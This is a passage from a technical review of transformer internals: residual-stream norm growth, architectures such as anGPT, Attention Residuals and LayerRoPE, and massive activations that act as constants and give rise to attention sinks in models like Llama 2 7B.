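The large gains all come from short training runs, so the scaling may mainly speed up early training. But the runs also differ in data and model size, and one result at an intermediate length is a counterexample. Srivastava and Kanan trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 80 tokens per parameter, with a learning rate chosen separately for each method, and found that the scaling raised average benchmark accuracy from 48.0 to 50.9 percent.

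The effect also depends on where the scaling factor is applied. In the 130-million-parameter model, Sun and colleagues reduced perplexity from 26.73 to 25.76 by scaling the inputs of sublayers, but only to 26.53 by scaling their outputs. Scaling the outputs limits the residual stream's growth more directly, so limiting that growth is probably not the whole reason for the gain. In an image model, however, scaling the outputs raised accuracy from 67.91 to 68.75 percent, while scaling the inputs lowered it to 66.43 percent.

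### Depth use in models with 12 to 32 layers

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained pre-norm models that differed only in their number of layers, and tuned the learning rate for each depth (*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*). Deeper models had higher variance after the last layer, and their Jacobians were closer to the identity.

They also scored how useful the layers are by replacing each one with its best linear approximation and counting the layer as effective if the loss rose by more than 10 percent.

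| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 13.47 |

By this count, the share of effective layers falls from 100 to 56 percent. (The paper's text gives 75 and 53 percent, which doesn't fit the counts for the shallowest model.) The number of effective layers still rises from 12 to 18, so the deeper models use some of their extra depth.

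Muhtar and colleagues' causal score measures how much skipping a layer changes what later layers add to the stream. The score was also lower in the deeper model, but partly because of how it is calculated. They average over all pairs of layers, then divide by the square root of the number of layers. If skipping a layer had the same average effect in both models, the 32-layer model would score 39 percent lower than the 12-layer one.

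These experiments show that variance and weak layers increase together, but they do not establish a cause. A deeper network can divide the same computation into smaller steps, and each step would then be closer to the identity even if the norm stayed constant. Muhtar and colleagues describe the relationship as an association. They then varied weight decay, the length of training sequences, the sharing of keys and values between attention heads, and the use of mixture-of-experts layers, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. Changes that lowered the variance tended to improve the layer scores, but each also changes much else about the model.

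### Keeping the stream at a nearly fixed length

The approximately normalized transformer (anGPT) limits norm growth more strictly. Franke and colleagues removed the normalization before each sublayer, so attention and the MLP receive the stream h directly. Each update to h then takes three steps.

First, the sublayer computes its output, multiplying by a constant after each matrix to keep the vectors' norms at about 1. A matrix with rows of norm 1 that turns d numbers into r numbers multiplies the norm of a typical vector by √(r/d), so the constant is √(d/r). For example, when an MLP expands its input fourfold, the matrix doubles the norm and the constant halves it.

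Second, the model normalizes the sublayer's output to a norm of exactly 1. Call the result a.

Third, it moves the stream part of the way towards a and corrects the length:

h′ = ν · (h + α(a − h)), with ν = 1/√(1 − 2α + 2α²)

The model learns a separate step size α for each dimension. The correction ν is right if h and a both have norm 1 and are at right angles. (The paper omits the inverse square root that its own definition requires.) With α at 0.1 in every dimension, the mixture has norm 0.906, and multiplying by 1.104 restores it to 1. If the cosine between h and a is 0.3 instead, the new norm is 1.03. If that update were repeated, the norm would level off at about 5.6. An earlier design, nGPT, prevents growth completely by dividing by the actual norm after every update.

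In anGPT, the norm of the residual stream can affect the sublayers because nothing divides it out first. But it can store little information when every token's vector has nearly the same norm.

Franke and colleagues trained models with half a billion parameters on 5 to 70 billion tokens. To reach the same loss, a pre-norm model with normalized queries and keys needed on average 1.4 times as much training as anGPT, though each training step of anGPT took about 3 percent longer. The fitted scaling exponents were nearly identical, so the advantage did not clearly grow with scale. The researchers ran each configuration with one random seed and did not test the models on downstream tasks.

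The fixed length may explain only part of this improvement. In a smaller ablation on 10 billion tokens, anGPT improved on a plain pre-norm model by 3.8 percent, but normalizing the plain model's queries and keys gave a 2.1 percent improvement by itself. anGPT also bounds the size of its weights and needs neither weight decay nor warm-up.

### Replacing addition with a weighted average

Attention Residuals, from the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replace the running sum itself. As *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) summarizes the motivation, a growing sum in which every output has the same weight leaves each layer with a shrinking share, which the Kimi team calls dilution. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the replacement as follows. Let v₀ be the token's embedding and vᵢ the output of layer i. The input to layer l is

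aₗ = Σ wᵢ vᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(qₗ · RMSNorm(vᵢ))

The sum covers the embedding and all earlier outputs. Each layer has one learned query vector qₗ, but the weights still vary from token to token because the outputs do. The weights add up to 1, so aₗ is never longer than the longest vector in the average.

If three earlier outputs have scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. RMSNorm inside the score prevents an output from getting a higher weight merely because it is long, but it does not shorten the vectors in the average, so magnitude still affects the mixture. If the third output were ten times as long as the first, it would contribute more, 1.07 against 0.79.

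Keeping every earlier output takes a lot of memory. A block version sums the outputs within each block of layers as usual and applies the weights only to the block totals. The 80-billion-parameter model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses this version, with eight attention and expert sublayers per block.

In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) compared their own implementation with a standard transformer. They also tested Delta Block, a variant that keeps the ordinary residual stream and adds a weighted average of the changes made by earlier blocks. The table gives validation perplexities after 10,000 training steps.

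| Parameters | Standard | Attention Residuals, as reimplemented | Delta Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 38.71 | 37.39 | 37.08 |
| 533 million | 32.00 | 31.75 | 31.16 |
| 1.0 billion | 29.70 | 31.76 | 29.19 |
| 7.6 billion | 17.43 | 18.58 | 16.00 |

The poor results at the two larger sizes are weak evidence against the Kimi team's design. Luo and colleagues averaged over cumulative states, each of which includes all the earlier ones, so neighbouring candidates were nearly the same and the weights became almost uniform in deep layers. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026), like *Depth Memory*, describes the Kimi team's design as averaging over the separate outputs instead. The largest models were also trained on only about 1.3 billion tokens. The comparison does suggest that results can improve without limiting the stream's growth, because Delta Block did best at every size while keeping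 the ordinary sum.

### Enlarging the growth: LayerRoPE

Srivastava and Kanan go further and let the stream grow more than usual. Their method, LayerRoPE, puts a gain on both sides of each sublayer:

x′ = x + γ_write ⊙ F(γ_read ⊙ x/rms(x))

Ordinary pre-norm has only the gain on the input and learns a separate one for each layer. LayerRoPE has four gain vectors, one for the input and one for the output of each kind of sublayer, and all layers share them. To adapt a shared gain to layer ℓ, counted from 0, the model multiplies it by

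e^a · (ℓ + 1)^b

where a and b are learned numbers. It also rotates pairs of entries in the gain vector by an angle that depends on the layer, as the position encoding RoPE does with queries and keys for a token's position.

All the exponents b start at −0.5, so both gains initially shrink with depth as 1/√(ℓ + 1). For the input gain, this is the same schedule as LayerNorm Scaling. During training, the input exponents stayed negative, but the output exponents became positive. The output multiplier was then 6 to 25 times as large in the last layer as in the first, which corresponds to exponents of about 0.6 to 1.0 over 24 layers. Late blocks therefore receive a weaker input, and their output is amplified more.

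A larger stream need not make these blocks ineffective. By the Jacobian formula, a block with read multiplier r and write multiplier w departs from the identity by roughly r · w · F′/σ, so a large w can offset a large σ. Halving the read multiplier also halves the queries and the keys, which divides attention scores by four and spreads attention more evenly, unless the weights adjust.

At 1.3 billion parameters, the final variance of LayerRoPE's residual stream was 4 times that of the pre-norm model and 14 times that of the model with LayerNorm Scaling, which makes the stream about 2 and 3.7 times as long. The measurement leaves out the first token, whose massive activations would distort it. LayerRoPE nevertheless did better than both. At 6.7 billion parameters, after 11.7 billion tokens, its loss was 2.377, compared with 2.464 for LayerNorm Scaling and 2.545 for pre-norm. Srivastava and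 Kanan estimate that it reaches the loss of the 1.3-billion-parameter pre-norm model with 3.4 times less computation.

In very narrow models with 48 to 512 layers, LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers and pre-norm stopped improving after 256, while LayerRoPE improved with almost every increase in depth up to 512. In a looped model, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly, LayerRoPE increased the norm of the repeated state from about a thousand to about a billion, and perplexity still fell from 12.49 to 12.09.

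These results show that a larger stream doesn't necessarily make a model worse or prevent it from benefiting from more layers. They don't establish that growth itself is beneficial, because LayerRoPE changes several things at once. In a 134-million-parameter model with Peri-LN, the full method lowered the loss by 0.047, and the rotation alone, which doesn't change the length of the gain vector, lowered it by 0.019. LayerRoPE also tolerates much higher learning rates, which could help for reasons unrelated to the size of the stream.

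### Other causes of weak late layers

A different training procedure can make late layers more useful without any change to normalization. Kapl and colleagues trained pre-norm models that start with a few layers and grow during training by repeatedly copying layers from the middle of the network. At 1.7 billion parameters, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy on the variable-assignment problems by layer 18, whereas the grown models improved up to the last layer. The model trained with the better of the two growing methods matched the ordinary model's loss of 1.96 but solved 18.6 percent of mathematical word problems, compared with 13.8 percent. The growing procedure might also alter the norms, so this result does not rule out a role for them.

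*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth in the language models it covers, probably because many layers do similar work and their errors average out. This explanation does not involve norms. If it is right, each layer of a deeper model would matter less even if the residual stream's norm stayed constant. Measuring how much each layer matters in a model like nGPT, whose norm cannot grow, would help to decide between this explanation and norm growth. If norm growth is the main cause, late layers should matter more in such a model than in an otherwise similar pre-norm model.

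## Four activations in Llama 2 7B that act as constants

Measurements of norm growth often leave out the first token of a text because a few of its entries are so large that they would dominate the averages. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these entries and tested what they do. They are the largest numbers in the residual stream, so they are an obvious place to look for information stored in magnitude.

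### Size and location

Their main example is Llama 2 7B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. For a sentence of about ten tokens, the hidden state after a layer (the vectors of all tokens together) contains about 40,000 numbers, of which at most four are massive. These lie in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. A text without a full stop or newline has only two.

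Sun, Chen and colleagues count an entry as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the hidden state. The table lists the five largest magnitudes in three models.

| Model | Largest | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 157 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 51 | 47 | 0.4 |
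| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 468 | 303 | 0.3 |

In Llama 2 13B, the drop in magnitude from 781 to 51 clearly separates the massive activations from the rest. The separation is less clear in Llama 2 7B, where the fifth-largest activation exceeds 100 and is nearly 800 times the median.

In the two Llama models, the massive activations appear within a single early layer (layer 2 in the 7B model, layer 4 in the 13B model). They stay nearly constant through the middle layers and shrink in the last few. Their dimensions are fixed for each model, but models differ in which tokens have them:

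| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | Llama 2 13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token and first full stop or newline | Llama 2 7B and its chat version |
| First token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" and "of" | Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon 40B, Phi-2 |

Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models use the first token because every later token can attend to it, and punctuation because it carries little meaning. It hardly matters which token comes first. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put every vocabulary item in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. At least 98 percent of the items developed massive activations in each model, and in Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 did. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the affected tokens spike tokens and the affected dimensions spike channels.

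Massive activations are different from outlier dimensions, which are large at many tokens. Dettmers and colleagues (2022) count a dimension as an outlier if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and at more than 6 percent of tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues required this to hold in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which contained massive activations.

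### Setting the entries to zero or to their average

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether and how the model uses the massive activations by overwriting them in the layer where they first appear and letting the model compute the remaining layers as usual. Setting them to zero tests whether the model needs them at all. Setting each to its average over 100 texts keeps it large but removes the variation between texts, which tests whether the model uses that variation.

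The table shows perplexity on three text datasets and average zero-shot accuracy (with no worked examples in the prompt) on five multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Intervention | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| | Zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| | Average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
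| | Zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| | Average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Both models stop working when these few activations are set to zero. They score slightly below the 40 percent or so expected from guessing, since three of the five tests offer two answers and the other two usually offer four. The infinite perplexity is probably a numerical overflow, because a softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero. A later replication on Llama 2 7B obtained a perplexity of 8,977, which is still far too high for a working language model.

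As a control, the researchers set the same number of median-sized entries to zero, which did no harm. This control matches the number of entries but not the size of the change, because zeroing an entry of 0.2 barely moves a vector, while zeroing the two largest entries moves it by about 3,000. The control therefore rules out only the possibility that zeroing any few entries would harm the model.

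The averaging test is more informative. In Llama 2 7B, it typically shifts the two largest entries by 141 and 83, hundreds of times the size of the median entry, but the model still performs as well as before.

### How little the values vary

A magnitude code needs values that differ from one input to another. If a network wrote the digits 1 to 9 as multiples of one vector and used them equally often, the standard deviation of the multiples would be 52 percent of their mean. Massive activations vary far less across the 100 texts:

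| Entry | Llama 2 7B, mean ± standard deviation | Relative spread | Llama 2 13B, mean ± standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2,556.8 ± 141.0 | 5.5% | −1,277.5 ± 14.6 | 1.1% |
| Second largest | −1,507.0 ± 83.0 | 5.5% | −787.8 ± 8.0 | 1.0% |
| Median-sized | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 150% | −0.3 ± 0.6 | 200% |

Activations with a small relative spread could still encode information. A spread of 141 is large in absolute terms, and a sufficiently precise reader could distinguish many levels within it. But the averaging test shows that Llama 2 7B can predict text without any such levels.

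Normalization probably makes most of this variation unreadable. The two entries in Llama 2 7B have the same relative spread, as they would if they always grew and shrank in proportion. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also report that the ratios between spike channels are nearly fixed. The two Llama entries account for almost all of the vector's length, so scaling both by the same factor is almost the same as rescaling the whole vector, which RMSNorm cancels.

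By the same reasoning, the exact size of the constant should matter little to the sublayers that take it as input. If both entries were half as large, they would still dominate the vector, and the normalized result would be nearly the same. But late layers cancel massive activations by adding values of the opposite sign, and they would then add too much. These predictions are calculated from the formula, and the two interventions do not test them.

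The large values indicate whether a token is a spike token. In Llama 2 7B, the only feature of the text that affects this is the position of the first full stop or newline. The values therefore carry almost no information about the text, although they are essential to the model.

The averaging test replaces only the massive entries, so the rest of the spike token's vector could still carry information. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the whole vector across inputs in Qwen3-4B. This model adds no start-of-text marker, so its first token is an ordinary word that varies between texts. Once the massive activations had appeared, the first token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction for every input, and its norm stayed stable through the middle layers.

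Shi and colleagues consider this rigidity a drawback because it makes attention less responsive to the input. They reduced it by masking some dimensions of the attention input where RMSNorm has large gains. This raised accuracy on five benchmarks by 0.09 to 0.85 percentage points without further training. Such small improvements are weak evidence that the constancy itself is harmful.

### A bias term inside attention

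In a linear layer y = Wx + b, the bias b is a constant that the layer adds whatever the input is. Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that massive activations give attention a similar constant. From the layer after they appear, most attention goes to the spike tokens. An attention head's output at token k is a weighted average of value vectors, which splits into two sums:

output at k = Σ pₖᵢ vᵢ (over spike tokens) + Σ pₖᵢ vᵢ (over all other tokens)

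Here pₖᵢ is the share of attention that token k gives to token i, and vᵢ is the value vector of token i.

For the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the spike tokens in Llama 2 7B are "Summer" and the first full stop. The first sum was nearly the same at every token and very similar across four other inputs, in each of the three layers examined (3, 15 and 30). The spike tokens thus add almost the same vector everywhere, although the architecture has no parameter for it. Sun, Chen and colleagues call this an implicit attention bias. They show the similarity in plots but don't measure it numerically, so it isn't clear how constant the sum is.

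The sum can be constant only if the attention shares are also stable. Suppose that all spike tokens in a text have the same value vector v. A token that gives them 90 percent of its attention receives 0.9v, and one that gives them 80 percent receives 0.8v. The second token also gives the rest of the text twice as much attention. So if a head uses spike tokens to control how much other information it adds, it does this by varying the attention share, while the massive activation stays fixed. Explicit bias vectors can take over this role, and GPT-2 models trained with them develop no massive activations.

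### Vision transformers

Some vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, also have massive activations. In the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, they occur in fixed dimensions but at different patches in different images. The large version of MAE has none. In CLIP, setting the two largest activations to zero significantly reduced accuracy on ImageNet, but replacing them with their averages made almost no difference.

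Sun, Chen and colleagues ran a stricter test on a version of DINOv2 with four registers, which are extra tokens that do not correspond to any part of the image. In the largest model of this version, one register holds all the massive activations. They replaced the entire vector of every register, after every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, whereas the averaging test on language models replaced only a few entries. The largest model's accuracy remained at 87.0 percent, and that of three smaller ones changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

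### The same tests on 18 language models

Results from two Llama models may not hold for transformers in general. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the interventions on 18 models, with and without a start-of-text marker. They found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B. The table shows the effect of zeroing them in the other 17 models, with the marker included.

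| Effect of zeroing | Perplexity on WikiText before and after |
|---|---|
| Collapse | Llama 2 7B (5.13 to 8,977), Llama 3.2 1B (9.07 to 6,249), Llama 3.2 3B (7.26 to 18,441), OLMo 7B 0724 (7.14 to 15,550), Mistral 7B (4.99 to 26 million), Gemma 7B (6.40 to 2.8 × 10²⁴) |
| Moderate damage | Falcon 7B (10.89 to 110), Gemma 2 2B (8.05 to 102), Gemma 3 4B (6.88 to 172) |
| Little or none | GPT-2 (30.42 to 30.57), Phi-2 (64.40 to 64.30), OPT 6.7B (10.99 to 10.99), Falcon 2 11B (4.91 to 5.28), Gemma 2 9B (6.38 to 7.09), Gemma 3 1B (9.79 to 10.21), Gemma 3 12B (5.49 to 5.52), Phi-4 (6.08 to 6.23) |

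The averaging result held up much better than the zeroing result. Replacing massive activations with their averages left perplexity on WikiText within 0.02 of the original in all 17 models. Without the marker, the same replacement raised perplexity slightly in two models, from 8.47 to 9.00 in Gemma 3 4B and from 14.35 to 14.91 in Gemma 3 12B. Both models also have massive activations at content words such as "polished" and "cold", so a single average may fit the affected tokens less well.

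Some models in the last group got noticeably worse when their massive activations were removed, although Owen and colleagues conclude that many massive activations are harmless to remove. Loss rose by about 0.11 in Gemma 2 9B, more than the increase Baroni and colleagues measured on OpenWebText after removing every LayerNorm from GPT-2. In Gemma 3 1B, perplexity on PG-19, a collection of books, rose from 16.56 to 21.01.

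Nobody knows what separates the three groups. Model size does not explain the difference, since zeroing damages Gemma 3 4B much more than its 1B and 12B relatives. Most models that lose nothing from zeroing have ordinary MLPs instead of gated ones, which multiply two intermediate vectors together, but zeroing does damage Falcon 7B, which has an ordinary MLP. Owen and colleagues see a weak tendency for the damage to be worse when massive activations rise abruptly, stay flat and fall abruptly, though Gemma 7B is an exception.

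Without the start-of-text marker, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B have no massive activations and predict text badly, even when nobody alters their activations. Perplexity in Gemma 2 9B is 123 without the marker, but 7.09 with the marker present and the massive activations set to zero. Most of the harm from removing the marker must therefore come from something other than the loss of massive activations.

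Zeroing massive activations at a single layer might also remove them only partly. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that these activations develop in several stages in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, and that blocking one stage had only a partial effect. They also grow in several steps in Falcon 2 11B, so later layers could restore some of what zeroing removed.

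This is unlikely to explain GPT-2's tolerance. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, removed massive activations from the MLP outputs in the layers that generate them. Perplexity on WikiText rose only from 14.80 to 14.91 in GPT-2, but from 6.94 to 21,601 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.52 to 71,836 in Qwen2.5 7B. They also report a collapse after setting the activations to a mean. Their mean is taken over all entries of the tensor, most of which are tiny, so this is nearly the same as setting the activations to zero and doesn't contradict the averaging test.

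Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the rest. When Raman and colleagues removed the large values one step earlier, just before the MLP's last matrix, perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B rose only to 7.15. Yet in Llama 3.2 3B, the same intervention reduced the largest MLP output from 328 to 24, which should have been as damaging as removing it directly. Later layers might have regenerated the massive activations, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw no sign of this in Llama 3 8B. When they blocked the first layer's MLP output at the start-of-text marker, the marker's norm stayed within twice that of other tokens at every depth. Raman and colleagues give two baseline perplexities for Llama 3.2 3B on WikiText, 5.57 and 7.83, so this result needs replication before it can be treated as evidence against the others.

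## How RMSNorm turns a massive activation into an attention sink

Attention reads the residual stream only after normalization has reduced massive activations to a moderate size, so a spike token cannot attract attention simply because its entries are huge. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama and Qwen models, an early MLP adds the huge values and RMSNorm then turns every vector that contains them into nearly the same vector. Many attention heads give high scores to the key computed from that vector, which makes the token an attention sink.

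### How spikes appear and disappear

Sun, Canziani and colleagues count each attention or MLP sublayer as one block, so a 32-layer model has 64 blocks. Odd-numbered blocks are attention sublayers and even-numbered blocks are MLPs.

| Model | Blocks in total | Blocks that add the spike | Blocks that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70 and 72 |

In Llama 2 7B, the entries of spike tokens are no larger than those of other tokens until block 4, the MLP of layer 2, writes extreme values into the spike channels. The residual connection carries these values forward. The middle blocks typically add values to these channels that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike. Block 62, the MLP of layer 31, then cancels the spike by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Qwen2.5 14B, four late blocks share this cancellation, and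 one of them is an attention sublayer.

### A quadratic amplifier

The MLPs in these models use a design called SwiGLU. It multiplies the normalized vector h by two matrices, combines the results entry by entry, and maps the product back to the stream:

F(h) = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h) )

SiLU(a) = a/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. For example, SiLU(5) is 4.97 and SiLU(−5) is −0.03. In 1,024 sentences, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU barely changed the direction or length of the gate vector W_gate h at spike tokens. We can therefore omit SiLU from the formula for these tokens.

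Write gᵢ and uᵢ for the i-th rows of W_gate and W_up, and wₖᵢ for the entry of W_down that connects hidden unit i to output dimension k. Then

F(h)ₖ ≈ Σ wₖᵢ (gᵢ · h)(uᵢ · h) = hᵀUₖh, with Uₖ = Σ wₖᵢ gᵢuᵢᵀ

Each output is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of two entries of h. Transposing Uₖ does not change its value, so the symmetric matrix Sₖ = ½(Uₖ + Uₖᵀ) gives the same output. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors sⱼ of norm 1 with eigenvalues λⱼ, and so

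hᵀSₖh = Σ λⱼ (sⱼ · h)²

In the spike channels of Llama 2 7B, one eigenvalue λ is orders of magnitude larger than the others, which leaves only the term λ(s · h)². If the learned gain is merged into the weights, h has norm √d. With θ as the angle between h and s, the projection s · h is √d cos θ, and the output is

F(h)ₖ ≈ λ d cos²θ

The last step printed in the paper is λ√d cos θ, but √d cos θ should be squared, which gives λd cos²θ. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector in a random direction has an average cos²θ of 1/4,096, so d cos²θ averages 1. For a vector with a cosine of 0.5 to s, d cos²θ is 1,024. Without the square, the factor would be only 32.

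The large eigenvalue comes from a few hidden units. W_down has unusually large entries for these units, and their rows in W_gate and W_up point in nearly the same direction. If both rows are multiples of s, the product of their dot products with h is a multiple of (s · h)². The spike channels also share nearly the same s, so a token whose vector aligns with this trigger direction produces spikes in all of them. The ratio between two spikes is then the ratio of their eigenvalues. For the two averages in Llama 2 7B, 2,557 and −1,507, it would be about −1.7. A shared factor (s · h)² would also explain why both entries had the same relative spread of 5.5 percent across texts.

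Reversing h makes the MLP's gate inputs negative, and SiLU then maps them to nearly zero. The MLP therefore gives different outputs for h and −h, whereas a pure quadratic form would give the same output for both. Models trained with other MLP designs also develop spikes, so SwiGLU is an efficient amplifier but isn't necessary for spikes to form.

### Why first tokens and delimiters spike

Over 98 percent of vocabulary items develop massive activations at the start of a text, but the same items rarely do so later on. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it an attention share of 1 whatever its score. The output of the attention sublayer is then a fixed linear function of the normalized vector:

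output = Σ W_O W_V h (summed over heads)

Here W_V computes a head's value vector and W_O maps it back to the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that the combined map, which is the same in every text, steers first tokens toward the trigger direction. To bring tens of thousands of different tokens near one direction, a linear map would have to amplify something that nearly all their embeddings share. The few tokens that end up elsewhere fit this explanation. They are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, and their embeddings are still close to their initial values, so they may lack the shared component.

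An experiment with repeated words supports the idea that isolation matters more than position. When a text consists of one repeated word, every copy averages over identical value vectors, so its attention output equals the first token's. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) proves that all copies have the same hidden vector if the model does not add position information to the embeddings. All the copies should become spike tokens and share the attention.

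To test this, Gu and colleagues measured the share of heads that give the first token more than 30 percent of their attention on average in 64-token texts. On ordinary text, the share was 92.5 percent in Llama 2 7B and 99.0 percent in Llama 3 8B. On repeated tokens, it fell to zero in both models. GPT-2 XL adds a learned position vector to each embedding, so its first token remains distinguishable, and its share fell only from 77.0 to 62.3 percent.

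Full stops and newlines can attend to earlier tokens, but in early layers they behave almost as if they were alone. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the embeddings of these delimiters are nearly parallel to RMSNorm's gain vector, so they are unusually long after normalization. As a result, several heads focus on the delimiter itself when processing it. The attention output is then close to that of an isolated token, and the same linear map moves it toward the trigger direction. It is still unclear why only the first full stop or newline in a text spikes in Llama 2 7B, even though later ones have the same embedding.

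### From a spike to a fixed key

Suppose that a spike token in a model with 4,096 dimensions has entries of 2,000 and 1,000 in its two spike channels and 0.2 in every other dimension. Its norm is

√(2,000² + 1,000² + 4,094 × 0.2²) ≈ 2,236

and dividing by √4,096, or 64, gives an rms of 34.9. With all gains set to 1, RMSNorm turns the entries into about 57, 29 and 0.006. In an ordinary token with entries of 0.2 throughout, each entry would become 1. The content outside the spike channels is therefore about 175 times weaker than in an ordinary token.

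RMSNorm thus almost erases what distinguishes one spike token from another. Two tokens with these same spikes but unrelated content elsewhere would have a cosine similarity of 0.99997. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the vectors of different spike tokens vary before block 4 but have cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

The calculation also suggests why models cancel the spikes before the last layer. The model must also predict the token that follows a spike token. If the spikes were still in place, the unembedding's input after the final normalization would be almost constant, with little other information for predicting that token.

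If a and b are the rows of a head's key matrix that belong to the two spike channels, the key of the token in the example is

k ≈ 57a + 29b

The same holds for every spike token with these proportions, so the head gives them all nearly the same key (before position encoding rotates it). Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that sink keys typically occupy one or two dimensions, although a head in Llama 2 7B has 128.

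Whether a head uses this key as a sink depends on its queries. In sink heads, the queries of ordinary tokens are closer to the constant key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. In other heads, they are about equally far from both. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than those of other tokens, which on its own would lower their scores. The attention score is

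|q||k| cos φ / √128

where φ is the angle between the query q and the key k. The cosine is so much larger for the first token that it more than makes up for the short key.

Suppose a query has norm 30, the sink key has norm 5 and their cosine is 0.8. The score is then 10.6. An ordinary key with norm 20 and a cosine of 0.05 scores only 2.7. Among 100 ordinary tokens, the sink receives 97 percent of the attention, and among 1,000 it receives 74 percent. Real sinks show a similar dilution, since the share of sink heads tended to fall in longer texts.

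The first token also has unusually short value vectors in Llama 3 8B. If a head gives 95 percent of its attention to a value vector of norm 0.1 and the rest to vectors of norm 2, its output has a norm of at most 0.195, compared with 2 if it attended only to one ordinary token. A head that attends mostly to the sink therefore adds very little to the residual stream.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-text marker. In the paper's example, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head makes a large update when its condition holds and a very small one when it does not. This head is in the first layer, where attention runs before any MLP can add a spike, so a model can also build a sink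 without one.

### Emergence in a single layer

Shi and colleagues (May 2026) attribute massive activations to a single layer in each model. For Qwen3-8B they name layer 7, which agrees with block 14 in the earlier analysis. The match is only partial for Qwen2.5-7B, where they name layer 4 but Sun, Canziani and colleagues list blocks 8 and 10, the MLPs of layers 4 and 5. They place the emergence in layer 6 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 of its instruction-tuned version, although Gu and colleagues found that the first token's hidden state was greatly enlarged from about layer 2 in the closely related Llama 3 8B. Different criteria for emergence might explain part of the disagreement.

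The later account mainly adds the role of the gain in the RMSNorm before the MLP. In Qwen3-4B, the gains lengthen the first token's vector about as much as other vectors until layer 7, where they lengthen it far more than the others. In that layer, an unusually large share of the vector's squared length is in the dimensions with the largest gains. This is compatible with the quadratic amplifier, because the gain can be merged into the MLP's weights and so becomes part of the quadratic form. If the gain doubles the length of the MLP's input, the output quadruples.

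Shi and colleagues then removed the two components of layer 7 separately. Without the RMSNorm, the first token still developed a massive activation, but a much smaller one. Removing RMSNorm removes both the gain and the division by the rms, so this test does not isolate the gain's effect. If the rms is below 1 at that depth, removing the division would by itself shrink the MLP's input.

Without the layer 7 MLP, massive activations still appeared in the middle layers but faded later. The researchers conclude that this MLP generates and sustains them. But they appeared without it, so other layers can produce them too, which weakens the claim that a single layer is responsible. The MLP also runs only once, so it cannot actively sustain the activations afterwards. Something in later layers must have made them fade.

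Attention sinks in Qwen3-4B appear clearly in layer 8, immediately after the spike. Shi and colleagues also describe a sink in layer 7, where the spike forms. The spike cannot have caused this sink, because the layer's attention sublayer runs before the MLP that creates the spike. They suggest that the first token's vector already points in a nearly fixed direction by then, and that the spike makes this direction dominant in later layers.

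### Removing the spike channels

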